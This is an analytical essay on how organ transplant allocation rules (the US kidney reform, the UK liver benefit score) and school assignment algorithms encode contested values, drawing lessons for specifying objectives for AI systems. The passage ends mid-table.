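# Lessons for AI value specification from organ allocation and school assignment algorithms

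## How public algorithms share out organs and school places

Organ allocation and school assignment systems are public algorithms that determine who gets a scarce good. When a donor dies, software ranks the patients who could receive each organ. Software also determines which children get in when a school has more applicants than seats. Each system follows an allocation rule, an exact procedure that determines who receives an offer and in what order.

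About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any given time, and surgeons performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). In the UK, 7,400 people were waiting in March 2024, while four or five donors a day gave about 3.5 organs each, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms*. School places are less scarce, since a district usually has a seat somewhere for every child, but the schools that most families want have too few.

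A market would give organs and school places to whoever paid most. But buying or selling an organ is a federal crime in the US under section 274e of title 42 of the US Code. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, also reject ability to pay as a plausible basis for allocating life-saving treatment. State schools charge no fees, so they cannot allocate places by price either.

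Scarce goods such as organs have often been shared out by the judgment of whoever held them. Before the UK had organ algorithms, an organ went to the transplant centre nearest the donor's hospital, and the doctors there chose a patient. NHS Blood and Transplant now says that process was neither equitable nor transparent. In Seattle in the 1960s, committees allocated dialysis machines partly by social worth, and critics objected that the policy favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues argue that a queue, though it looks more neutral, favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly and can wait without worrying about a job or childcare. A written rule at least gives the same answer for the same facts, and outsiders can read it.

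The people who design an algorithm have to decide what they want it to achieve. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, explains why this is difficult. Many policies are compromises between people with different goals, and they hold because nobody spells the goals out. Officials can agree on criteria for an emergency business loan without settling whether the scheme exists to save jobs or to get the money back. To automate the decision, they must choose one objective or specify how much weight to give each. Coyle's main example is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. To prevent grade inflation, it gave most weight to matching each school's past results, so strong pupils at weak schools lost the grades their teachers had predicted. The government had not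 stated this aim beforehand, and it abandoned the results after a few days of uproar.

The legal texts behind organ allocation also leave a lot open. The US regulation, *Allocation of organs* in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists several aims: making the best use of donated organs, avoiding futile transplants, promoting access for patients, and ranking patients from most to least urgent. It gives no figure for how much of one aim to give up for another. The people who program the ranking have to settle these trade-offs, because any ranking puts some patients ahead of others.

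### An organ offer, step by step

The process begins when a transplant hospital evaluates a patient and decides whether to list them. Hospitals apply different criteria, so a patient turned away by one may get a transplant at another. The hospital enters an accepted patient's blood type, medical urgency and other data into a national database. Most people call this database the waiting list, but the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that runs the US matching software, prefers the word "pool" because the order of patients changes with every organ (*Is it really a list?*).

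About 1% of people who die in the US could become donors. After a doctor has declared death, and often after the family has consented, the federally designated organ procurement organisation for the region takes charge of recovering the organs. Its staff enter the donor's blood type and tissue type and the size and condition of the organs into software that screens out incompatible patients and ranks the rest. The ranked list is called a match run. The ranking factors vary by organ. For livers, UNOS's *How we match organs* lists medical urgency, distance from the donor hospital and whether the patient is a child. For kidneys, the factors include waiting time, immune compatibility and survival benefit. Income, insurance and celebrity do not affect the ranking.

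The procurement organisation then sends out electronic offers, starting at the top of the list. Each patient's transplant team has one hour to accept or decline, and considers the logistics and the condition of the organ and the patient. If the team declines, the offer passes down the list. LifeSource's *Organ allocation* (2025), a guide from one procurement organisation, notes that the team does not have to tell the patient it turned an organ down.

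US regulation protects this right to refuse, and refusals have large effects. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist at NYU Langone Health, told ABC News about a large study that found a roughly 16-fold difference between centres in how quickly patients get a kidney. The difference is partly because some surgeons have more experience with kidneys from older or sicker donors. So the allocation rule sets the order of offers, but hospitals decide who joins the pool and which offers lead to transplants.

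The UK process has the same outline. Software checks which patients are eligible for a particular organ and ranks them, and clinicians at the transplant centre make the final decision. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains that livers are allocated in two ways. Since 2018, a national scheme has offered livers from donors who died of brain injury, about half of the supply, to the adult with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, which is the predicted gain in survival over five years from receiving that liver. When the donor died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to the closest transplant centre, where doctors still choose the recipient.

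### A school assignment round, step by step

Organs become available one at a time and at short notice, whereas a school assignment round handles a whole year's applicants together. School assignment also uses each applicant's own ranking of the available schools, an input that organ matching lacks.

Families start by listing schools in order of preference. San Francisco doesn't limit the length of the list, and New York City advises high school applicants to name at least 12 programmes. Each programme has a fixed number of seats and a ranking of applicants, which is set by policy, with a lottery to break ties. New York City Public Schools' *The Match* describes how the city sorts applicants into priority groups, with everyone in group 1 receiving an offer before anyone in group 2. Some programmes rank applicants by grades or auditions, but most use a random number within each group.

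New York City Public Schools' *Random Numbers in Admissions* gives the example of a school with 15 seats and 20 applicants. Ten applicants live or study in Brooklyn, which puts them in group 1, and all ten get offers regardless of their random numbers. The remaining five seats go to those with the best random numbers among the other ten applicants.

With hundreds of programmes, the lists interact, so software has to assign all the children together. Some districts use deferred acceptance, in which schools hold applicants provisionally until no rejected applicant has a school left to try. A child's place in line can therefore improve during the match. In an example from New York City, a child who is 75th in line at one programme moves up to 45th because 30 of the children ahead match to programmes they prefer. The city tells families that they gain nothing by listing schools in an order other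 than their true preference.

San Francisco calls its priorities for school places tiebreakers. For most high schools they are, in order, having a sibling at the school, coming from Willie Brown Middle School, and living in an area with low test scores. The order is strict, so an applicant with the top tiebreaker always goes ahead of one with several lower ones, according to SFUSD's *Tiebreakers*, a page from the city's school district. A child who gets none of the listed schools usually receives a place at their current school, if it offers the next grade, or at a nearby one with room. According to SFUSD's *Student assignment policy*, kindergarten applicants who list their neighbourhood school have a 94% chance of getting it.

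### Who writes the rules

In the US the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes allocation policy. UNOS programs the rules but does not write them. The OPTN's committees include transplant professionals, patients and donor families. *The Organ Transplantation System*, a government outline, describes how a committee drafts a proposal, collects comments from the public and the profession, revises the text and sends it to the OPTN's board. The board sends its policies to the federal health secretary for review, and the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency in the secretary's department, oversees the network.

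For more than 35 years, a single national contract covered all of the OPTN's work. HRSA's *Modernizing the Nation's Organ Donation, Procurement, and Transplantation System* describes how the agency separated the board from any contractor after Congress passed a reform law in 2023. The American Institutes for Research reports that the network's members also elected an entirely new board of 35. UNOS still held the contract for the matching system in December 2025. The board shares power with HRSA. In August 2026, it voted 26 to 1 to recommend raising the fee for registering a patient to $1,268, but the increase then needed HRSA's approval (HRSA, 2026).

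NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) runs organ allocation in the UK and answers to the four UK health departments. Advisory groups usually develop the policies in discussion with patient and professional bodies, and a review committee approves them on behalf of NHSBT's board (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Policies and guidance*). School assignment rules are local, and in San Francisco the Board of Education adopts them. In 2018 the board voted to replace the system the district had introduced in 2011. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) set out to explain that decision in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*.

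### The values, and whom each one picks

Five values recur in these systems:

- **Need**: the good goes to the person who will fare worst without it. For organs this usually means the sickest patient.
- **Usefulness**: the good goes where it will do the most. For a liver, that is the patient who will live longest with it.
- **Benefit**: the good goes to the person for whom it makes the biggest difference, comparing life with it and life without it.
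- **Equal chances**: nobody can split a liver or a school seat, so treating people equally means giving each the same chance, as in a lottery.
- **Extra priority for the disadvantaged**: people who have had less in life, or who start from a worse position, move up. San Francisco's tiebreaker for areas with low test scores is of this type.

British officials considered need, usefulness and benefit when they designed the liver scheme. The British Liver Trust tells patients that all three are important but cannot be given equal weight, "because they would each pick a different person". An invented case with five patients and one liver that suits them all illustrates this.

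| Patient | Expected years without the liver | Expected years with it | Gain | Value that picks this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 6 | 5.75 | Need |
| B | 6 | 14 | 8 | Usefulness |
| C | 1 | 12 | 11 | Benefit |
| D, who grew up poor and saw a specialist late | 2 | 9 | 7 | Priority for the disadvantaged |
| E, whose number came up | 3 | 8 | 5 | Equal chances |

More medical data would not settle the matter, since the figures in the table are already complete and the five answers still differ. Persad and colleagues point out that no medical criteria for allocation are value-free, because biomedical facts can establish a prognosis but somebody must still judge how to respond to it. They also conclude that no single principle captures everything that matters morally, so a defensible system has to combine several.

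One way to combine them is to add them up, giving each consideration a weight, which is its share of the total score. Suppose a committee cares about need and usefulness and rates each patient from 0 to 1 on both, in proportion to the years in the table. Patient A gets 1 for need and 0 for usefulness, B gets the reverse, and C gets about 0.87 and 0.75. If the weight on need is below about 22%, B receives the liver. Between about 22% and 85%, C does, and above that, A does. Choosing 60% instead of 40% would therefore make no difference for these five patients, but a small change near 85% could determine whether A or C gets the liver.

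### Putting a value into a form a machine can use

Value specification is the work of stating what a system should achieve precisely enough for a machine to act on it. It includes choosing weights and finding something to measure. A construct is what the designers care about, and the target variable is the quantity that the system predicts or maximises in its place. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses "construct" for abstractions such as teacher effectiveness, which people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives the example of an employer who wants software to find "good" employees. Since "good" is hard to define, the employer may settle for predicted sales figures, which turns the hiring problem into a sales-forecasting problem. In the UK liver scheme, the construct is benefit,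 and the target variable is the difference between two survival predictions that stop at five years.

A measure can differ from the construct it is meant to capture, even when the construct looks simple. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, a UK welfare benefit that depends on a claimant's monthly income. The software added up wages over a one-month window that started when the person applied. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall inside one window. The system would then treat £2,000 as the monthly wage and cut the benefit.

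That was a dispute about how to measure an agreed idea. A dispute over whether need should come before benefit is about the idea itself, so better measurement will not resolve it. Jacobs and Wallach want such disputes argued openly as disagreements about values, because the people most affected can hardly take part once the argument becomes mathematical.

Anyone writing an objective for an AI system has to do this work, often with little record of how others did it. Passi and Barocas spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that its members negotiated the definition of the problem as they went, rarely with explicit attention to ethics. Organ and school systems are easier to learn from because they are public and well documented, the people subject to them contest the rules, and their designers have had to revise them under scrutiny. NHSBT reviews a new organ scheme every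 three months at first and reconsiders its underlying principles after five years. In the US, the health secretary can require computer simulations of a proposed change before it takes effect.

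## Settling the purpose with the people affected

A committee has to agree on what a rule is for before it can choose what to measure or how to weigh it. The fullest public record of such an attempt concerns the US kidney rule, which the OPTN began to review in 2003 and replaced on 4 December 2014. In that time, its kidney committee held hearings and two national forums, studied more than 50 simulation runs and abandoned two complete designs. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* reconstructs the process from interviews, unpublished archives and published research. Robinson, who trained in law and studies how to govern software that makes important decisions about people, finds much to both criticise and admire in the kidney case.

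### The old rule and its faults

The first kidney rule, from the 1980s, favoured patients whose tissue closely matched the donor's, because poorly matched kidneys tended to fail. Tissue types correlate with race, so kidneys also tended to go to patients of the donor's race. In a talk hosted by the research institute Data & Society, Robinson explained that this disadvantaged Black patients, because their rate of kidney failure is about three times that of white Americans. Better anti-rejection drugs later made close matches less important. The OPTN gave them less priority, and waiting time gradually became the main factor.

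OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) accepted that people may see a queue as fair, but it listed several faults with relying on one. Long-lasting kidneys often went to patients with few years left, while younger patients got kidneys that wore out and had to be replaced. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008) reported that, by then, transplanted kidneys were most often lost because the recipient died while the kidney still worked. It also observed that the kidney rule, unlike the liver and lung rules, had no agreed central goal.

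Another flaw in the queue was that waiting time started when a hospital listed the patient, so people with good doctors began accumulating it early. Others spent years on dialysis, the treatment that cleans the blood by machine, before anyone referred them, and then joined at the back of the queue.

An earlier transplant, a pregnancy or a blood transfusion can leave a person sensitised, meaning that their immune system would attack kidneys from some or most donors. The most sensitised patients could hardly use their place in the queue. The old rule gave a flat four points to anyone incompatible with at least 80% of donors, which was too much for patients just over that line and almost useless to those incompatible with practically every donor. In 2010, the first group received transplants at a rate of 534 per 1,000 patient-years, more than double the rate for unsensitised patients, while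 the second group's rate was 24.

### Ranking patients by the years they would gain

In 2004 the OPTN's board asked the committee to consider basing a new rule on survival benefit. The resulting measure, life years from transplant (LYFT), is the benefit principle in numerical form. It is the candidate's estimated median lifespan with the kidney on offer minus their estimated median lifespan on dialysis. Both estimates come from statistical models fitted to earlier patients' records. The software would have to recalculate LYFT for every kidney, since it depends on the donor as well as the patient.

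The version the committee released for comment in 2008 combined LYFT with time on dialysis and an index of kidney quality. The committee expected it to add more than 3,000 years of life in its first year and to raise transplant rates for minority and sensitised patients.

Older patients stood to lose from a LYFT rule. In a simulation by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), a separate body that analyses the system's results, the share of kidneys going to people over 50 fell by about half, while the share going to people in their twenties tripled. Patients with diabetes also tended to score low. In an interview with his publisher, Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, Robinson says that a rule that maximises benefit also puts people at a disadvantage if their health has suffered from poor medical care. The evidence for this is weaker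 than for age. LYFT scores were similar on average across racial groups and types of insurance, although an average can hide the patients he has in mind.

The committee presented the idea at a forum in Dallas in February 2007, before hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer, spoke after lunch and was the first speaker without a medical degree or a doctorate. He had polycystic kidney disease, which slowly destroys the kidneys. He pointed out that patients who looked after themselves and kept their own kidneys working longer would be older when they needed a transplant, and so would rank lower. His daughters had inherited the disease and would face the same penalty.

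Robinson told his Data & Society audience that the committee abandoned the pure benefit approach after this meeting. But the OPTN's own papers show that the committee was still consulting on LYFT in September 2008 and discussed it at a second forum, in St Louis, in January 2009. It later gave complexity as the reason for dropping LYFT. Patients' priority could swing from one offer to the next, and hospitals with long lists could not keep everyone's medical tests up to date for a turn that might come at any time. Age and workability both counted against LYFT, and it is hard to tell from the documents which mattered more.

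In 2011, the committee next proposed giving the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of candidates likely to live longest, and offering the other 80% first to candidates within 15 years of the donor's age. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, called this age discrimination and said that nobody over 50 would ever get one of the best kidneys, Yee reported in *Younger patients would get best organs under kidney transplant program*. Federal officials then argued that the plan broke the Age Discrimination Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The committee consulted lawyers and dropped the 15-year band.

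### The compromise

The rule that took effect in 2014, which needs two scores, kept longevity matching for the best fifth of kidneys and went back to allocating the rest mainly by waiting time.

The kidney donor profile index (KDPI) grades donated kidneys, and a lower score is better. It combines ten facts about the donor, including age, height, cause of death and history of diabetes, using coefficients from a model of nearly 70,000 earlier transplants. For a donor between 18 and 50, each year of age adds 0.0128 to the total and diabetes adds 0.13, so diabetes counts for about as much as ten years of age. The software then converts the total into a percentile. A KDPI of 90% means that the kidney has a higher estimated risk of failure than the kidneys of 90% of the previous year's donors.

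The estimated post-transplant survival score (EPTS) is calculated from four facts about the candidate: age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier organ transplant. Again, lower is better. Each year of age above 25 adds 0.047. Candidates who have not started dialysis get an extra 0.130, while those on dialysis get an extra 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1). Diabetes adds 1.262 and reduces some of the other terms. A 50-year-old with no diabetes, dialysis or earlier transplant therefore scores 0.047 × 25 + 0.130 = 1.305, which is at the 18th percentile. A 25-year-old with diabetes and two years on dialysis scores about 1.50 and ranks behind the 50-year-old.

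Such cases let the committee say that the rule had no age cutoff, but age still dominates the outcome. In the committee's analysis, nearly 97% of adults aged 18 to 25 were in the top fifth, compared with just over 10% of those aged 46 to 55, and no one older than 54 was in it. Friedman Ross's warning was nearly right for the top fifth of kidneys, although older patients can still get one if no candidate with higher priority takes it.

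The score is also rough. Given two recipients, it correctly predicts which will live longer about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding every other available fact raised this only to 71%. The committee decided that the score was good enough to divide candidates into two groups but not to rank them.

KDPI then determines which of four sequences a kidney follows. Kidneys at 20% or below are offered to very highly sensitised patients and a few other groups, then to top-fifth candidates before other candidates. Children have priority for kidneys up to 35%. Kidneys above 85%, which hospitals often discard, are offered across a wider area from the start so that they are accepted sooner. Within each group, candidates are ranked by points, with one point for each year of waiting.

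A kidney patient's waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, even if the patient joined the list years later. Two of the OPTN's 11 regions asked the committee not to count dialysis before listing. One of them argued that dialysis clinics would have less reason to refer patients promptly, and some committee members disliked letting patients who joined late move ahead of people already waiting. Others replied that there are many rational reasons for joining late. One member argued that time with kidney failure is the nearest thing kidney medicine has to the urgency score used for livers.

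The committee replaced the flat bonus for sensitised patients with a scale based on how often they received compatible offers. Each point counts as a year of waiting, so the new bonus for the patients who are hardest to match equals about 200 years of waiting.

| Share of donors the patient cannot accept | Compatible offers per year, 2010 | Old points | New points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.79 | 0 | 0 |
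| 50–59% | 7.85 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 80–84% | 5.99 | 4 | 2.46 |
| 90–94% | 2.50 | 4 | 6.71 |
| 98% | 0.73 | 4 | 24.40 |
| 100% (rounded) | 0.09 | 4 | 202.10 |

Even 202 points don't help a patient who has no compatible donor nearby, so the rule also gives patients at 99% first priority for kidneys across their region, and patients at 100% first priority across the country.

Smaller choices also involved value judgments. Hospitals had recorded about 700 candidates' diabetes status as "unknown". The committee could have left these candidates out of the match or assumed they did not have diabetes. Instead, it assumed that they did, the least favourable assumption that kept them in the match, to give hospitals a reason to fill in the record.

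OPTN's *Interim Report to the Board of Directors* (2013) quantifies the compromise, which the committee judged a fair trade. The design kept only about a quarter of the life years projected for the most aggressive option, which combined LYFT with national sharing. But people over 50, who made up 63% of the waiting list, would get 52% of transplants under the compromise, compared with 10% under the aggressive option.

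The apparent size of the remaining gain depends on which years one counts. The headline figure of 8,380 extra life years annually comes from multiplying the median lifespan after transplant by the number of transplants under each rule, so it includes years that patients would have lived anyway on dialysis. The same simulations put the median gain over staying on the waiting list at 5.01 years per transplant under the old rule and 5.27 under the new one. Multiplying these gains by the number of transplants gives about 2,100 extra years annually, a quarter of the headline figure.

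### What happened after the launch

Sensitised patients benefited most clearly. Their transplant rate rose from 2.4% to 13.4% in the first year, and their median wait fell from more than 19 years to 3.2 years, according to the *Canadian Highly Sensitized Patient Program Report*. More kidneys had to travel to reach them, and the share of shipped kidneys that spent over 24 hours on ice rose from 21.4% to 29.2%. The longer time on ice raised the risk that a kidney would be slow to start working, but transplant survival at six months was no worse.

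Racial gaps in kidney transplants narrowed after the allocation rules changed. In the records analysed for *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*, Black patients' share of recipients rose from 32% to 36.4%. Before the change, white patients on the active list had a better chance of a transplant than Black or Hispanic patients at every level of sensitisation. *Transition probabilities between changing sensitization levels, waitlist activity status* reports no significant white advantage afterwards, except perhaps among the most sensitised, and recommends longer follow-up. Backdating waiting time probably accounts for much of the narrowing, because it gave the most credit to patients who had joined the list late.

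Older people received a smaller share of transplants, as everyone had expected. In the *Burden of excess mortality* data, the share of recipients aged 18 to 45 rose from about 25% to 32%, while the share aged 66 or over fell from 20% to 16.5%. Deaths within two years of transplant rose slightly, from 5.91% to 6.31%, and middle-aged recipients may have accounted for most of the increase. This is weak evidence against a rule meant to lengthen lives, because the new recipients had spent longer on dialysis, which harms health, and two years is too short to test a projected gain in lifespans of about 12 years.

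SRTR's simulations had forecast that children would keep the same access to kidneys. But *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Pediatric Kidney Transplantation* (Charnaya, Yu and colleagues, 2021) found that children's waiting times increased after 2014 for every racial group.

### Who took part, and what they changed

The OPTN held topic-by-topic hearings in 2005, the forums of 2007 and 2009, and written consultations in 2008, 2011 and 2012. The St Louis forum included the National Kidney Foundation, the American Association of Kidney Patients and the surgeons' and physicians' societies. Patients, donors and their relatives must also hold at least a quarter of the seats on the OPTN's board.

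Professionals nevertheless had more say than patients and the public, and the groups' preferences differed. OPTN's *Kidney Transplantation Committee Update* (2011) summarises 264 comments on the age-matching plan. Transplant professionals were more likely to favour it than patients, relatives and the general public, and professional organisations were more likely to favour it than patient groups. A slide headed "Plausible New Suggestions" reports that there were none.

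The last consultation, in late 2012, drew 225 comments, of which 121 supported the proposal and 96 opposed it. Forty-three objectors worried about older candidates and 29 about people with Grawe's disease. The committee's projections partly supported their concerns. Patients with polycystic kidney disease would get 830 transplants a year, the same as in 2010, but the number going to those aged 50 to 64 would drop from 475 to 412, and to those aged 65 or over from 140 to 103. The Polycystic Kidney Disease Foundation argued that its members tend to have fewer other illnesses and so do well after a transplant. The committee declined to add the diagnosis to the survival score.

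At its January 2013 meeting, the committee made one clear change in response to the comments. It required special consent only for kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, dropping its plan to make every patient state the worst KDPI they would accept. It rejected other requests or left them for later discussion. The OPTN's own ethics committee endorsed the plan as a significant improvement but asked for an explicit account of how each component related to justice and to utility (OPTN's *Ethics Committee* (2013)). The board approved the new system in June 2013 (OPTN's *Executive Summary* (2013)), and it launched about 17 months later.

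Participation had its main effect early, when it changed the purpose of the rule. By 2009 the committee had given up on maximising life years, and from then on it looked for gains that would not exclude any group. Comments on the finished design changed details.

### The boundaries that stayed in place

The process left one large source of unfairness almost unchanged. The country is divided into donation service areas, one for each organ procurement organisation, and a kidney went first to patients listed in the donor's area. SRTR examined factors that should not affect a patient's chance of a transplant, such as education and ethnicity, and found that the service area made the biggest difference. The median wait for a kidney was more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others.

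Robinson read thousands of pages from the ten-year process and found hardly any discussion of geography. He concludes that a detailed debate over one trade-off, here between total benefit and equal chances, draws attention away from other moral questions. A lack of political will, which he also mentions, is a better explanation, because the people in charge knew about the problem. The 2012 proposal mentions geographic variation among the faults of the old rule. UNOS's *Policy Oversight* records a board resolution that called the disparity "unacceptably high" and told each organ committee to define a measure of fairness by 30 June 2013. That same month the board approved the new kidney system with the service areas still in it.

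In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from just across the state line could go to a less sick patient in New Jersey. The suit put pressure on the OPTN, which within days replaced the service areas for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. In July 2018 HRSA told the OPTN that service areas could not be justified for any organ. Federal regulation forbids basing allocation on where patients live or register, except to the extent that sound medical judgment, efficiency and similar aims require it.

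For kidneys, the committee consulted on a circle of 500 nautical miles and settled on 250, a distance kidneys can usually travel by van instead of by plane. Candidates closer to the donor get extra points, but those points cannot move anyone outside the circle ahead of anyone inside it (OPTN, 2019). The board approved the plan in December 2019.

A group of transplant hospitals asked the federal health department to stop the policy. University hospitals in Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky and Alabama were among those that sued over it. The hospitals argued that surgeons would have to travel further, costs would rise, poorer patients would suffer, and the pandemic was the wrong time for such a change. They also accused UNOS of deciding the outcome in advance, citing a judge who had noted evidence of bad faith in an earlier case about livers.

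HHS (2021) replied that under the old boundaries, for example, a kidney from Minneapolis might go to a patient in Bismarck, 383 miles away, before one in Des Moines, 234 miles away, only because Bismarck was in the same service area. The department relied on simulations in which Black, Latino and low-income patients benefited. It said the sealed documents from the liver case did not change its view, and it let the policy go ahead.

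The hospitals' practical worries had some basis. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy*, which covers 160,325 transplants, shows that the share of kidneys allocated locally fell from 71% to 42% after the circles came in. Average time on ice rose from 17 hours to 19.6, and offers that skipped people on the ranked list rose from 1.5% to 13%. Hospitals were also using many more kidneys from donors whose hearts had stopped, so the circles don't account for all of these changes.

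The dispute has continued in the next redesign, continuous distribution, which would replace hard boundaries. In September 2023 the board told the committee to make that system reduce both unused kidneys and skipped candidates, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024). The committee must still decide how much distance should count, and areas that recover many kidneys have different interests from areas with long waiting lists.

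### Was the deliberation worth ten years?

Robinson thinks the kidney case shows that lay people can help shape a technical system. In his view, officials often use numbers as a "moral anesthetic" because it is easier to tell a patient that someone else scored higher than to admit that society has chosen between them. Public debate makes that choice visible. He also thinks debate creates opinions rather than uncovering ones people already had, and that the participants slowly came to accept a compromise none of them would have picked. For this to work, he says, people need experts who can explain the system, and forecasts from an analyst all sides trust.

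The claim that participation exposes flaws is partly right. Grawe explained why the age effect was unfair to a particular kind of patient, which no chart of averages would have revealed. But the simulations had already shown that older people would lose. The public added a judgment about whether that loss was acceptable, which modellers had no special authority to make. UK patients also noticed a problem with the expert-designed liver score and warned about it. But participation in the kidney debate missed the race adjustment in kidney function tests, which delayed when some Black patients could start accruing waiting time.

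Consent is harder to establish. Forty-three percent of the comments on the final proposal opposed it, and the critics included the American Association of Kidney Patients. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) nevertheless describes the new rule as widely praised by doctors and patient groups. Robinson himself speaks more carefully of "earned, mutual acquiescence" among people worn down by years of argument. The core of the compromise has lasted, which is one sign in his favour. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* shows that hospitals were still using the four KDPI sequences in late 2025.

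The people who consented were also an unusual group. Robinson suspects that the people with time for a community meeting on a Tuesday evening are mostly patients with good care and resources. Some activists' own doctors sat on the policy committees, which made compromise easier, but patients whom no hospital had listed were largely absent. Hospitals have a reason not to list them. One surgeon told a meeting that he could not risk being "a 95% surgeon in a 97% world", referring to the survival rates on which regulators grade transplant centres.

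The delay did harm, though how much depends on the value in dispute. If the simulations were right, each extra year under the old rule lost 8,380 life years by the OPTN's measure, or about 2,100 by the narrower one. Someone who cares only about life years would say that the mistake was rejecting LYFT, and that ten years of talk produced a worse rule. Someone who puts equal access first would say the talk prevented a serious injustice. The delay is harder to excuse for the changes that had little to do with this argument. Three areas had been testing the earlier start of the waiting clock since 2006, and the committee knew from 2010 data that the most sensitised patients received one compatible offer every 11 years. The patients these changes would have helped waited until 2014 because the OPTN put everything into one package.

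The law set limits that discussion could not change. The age-matching plan was simpler than LYFT and came out of a public forum, but a statute blocked it. Holman's lawyers got the geographic rules for lung allocation changed in under a week. Robinson suggests that committees work so hard for agreement partly because a losing side can take its case to a court, Congress or an agency. An agreement among the participants is therefore provisional, and lawyers need to check it early. The age objection did not reach the committee until about eight years into the review.

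There are quicker ways to consult people. For lungs, the OPTN later used a survey to help set the weights. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* considers whether AI could help large groups deliberate without the time that forums and citizens' assemblies take. But the kidney record suggests that collecting more opinions would not have been enough. The committee received 264 comments in 2011 and judged that none offered a plausible new suggestion. Robinson gives much of the credit to people meeting face to face over many years and looking at the same forecasts.

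## Choosing what to measure

A target variable can come to differ from the purpose it stands for. The UK liver scheme shows how, because NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) has published both the scheme's aim and its statistical methods. In 2013, NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group set up a working group to compare ways of offering livers to adults. According to NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the working group was told to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. These instructions set no time limit on survival, but the score used to rank patients since 20 March 2018 counts only the next five years.

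### The options the working group compared

Until 2018, local centres chose the recipient, and most used UKELD, a UK score for the severity of liver disease, to pick their sickest suitable patient. The working group compared this arrangement with rankings by need, usefulness and benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a set of slides for transplant staff, reports the results of a simulation using 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013.

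| Ranking | Patients who died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Existing arrangement | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Usefulness | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking patients by benefit resulted in the same number of deaths as ranking them by need and only 75 more patient-years, or about three weeks per patient. Ranking by need would have been simpler, because it requires one survival prediction per patient instead of two.

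The patient-years in the table combine expected survival on the list with expected survival after a transplant, which NHSBT's model counts only up to five years. The totals average about four years per patient, which is consistent with that limit. A simulation scored this way could not measure how much a five-year limit would harm patients who might live for decades.

### How the score works

The Transplant Benefit Score comes from two statistical models, M1 and M2. NHS Blood and Transplant's methods paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) describes both in detail. M1 predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list without a transplant. The statisticians originally fitted it to 4,827 registrations from 2006 to 2012, and they counted removal from the list because of worsening illness as death.

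M2 predicts how long the same patient would survive with the liver on offer. It originally drew on 3,484 transplants from the same years. It counts the failure of the new liver as the end of survival, even if the patient lived on and had another transplant. Both models have one version for patients with liver cancer and another for everyone else.

These are Cox models, a standard tool for analysing survival times. Each starts from a baseline curve, which shows the proportion of typical patients still alive over time. The model then multiplies the risk of death by a hazard ratio, a number calculated from facts about the patient. If 80% of typical patients survive the first year, a patient with a hazard ratio of 2 has a predicted chance of survival of 0.8², or 64%. At launch the score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, including blood results, the type of liver disease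 and both people's ages.

The records used for M1 had a gap because centres had generally given livers to the sickest patients, who therefore left the list just when they were most likely to die. Without a correction, the records would make waiting look safer than it was. The statisticians compensated by giving more weight to patients who stayed on the list but resembled those who had left it, which made the estimates less precise.

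The score is the difference between the two predictions:

Transplant Benefit Score = area under the M2 survival curve − area under the M1 survival curve, both from 0 to 5 years

The area under a patient's survival curve is the average time that patients with the same characteristics would live during the five-year period. Someone certain to survive all five years has an area of 5 years, and someone with an even chance of dying immediately or surviving all five has an area of 2.5 years. The software evidently works in days, since the slides give example scores such as 690 and 304.

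The British Liver Trust tells patients that the calculation is the difference between their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant, which would be a different score. Suppose that two patients would both die within five years without a transplant, one after three months and the other after four years. With a transplant, each has an 80% chance of being alive at five years and would live 4.4 of those years on average. The charity's version would score them equally, but NHSBT's gives the first a gain of 4.15 years and the second 0.4, because it takes account of when people die.

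M2 is a weak predictor. Given two recipients, the version statisticians prepared in 2021 correctly identifies whose transplant will last longer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The US kidney committee would not rank candidates by a score that reached about 69%, though that figure is a different statistic, so the comparison is loose. Still, NHSBT uses its prediction to rank individual patients and calculates their scores to five decimal places.

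### Five years or a lifetime

The five-year limit matters most when patients differ in age. In this invented case, a liver could go to either a 30-year-old or a 62-year-old.

| Expected years of life | 30-year-old | 62-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| **Gain within five years** | **0.6** | **1.8** |
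| Whole lifetime, without a transplant | 9 | 3 |
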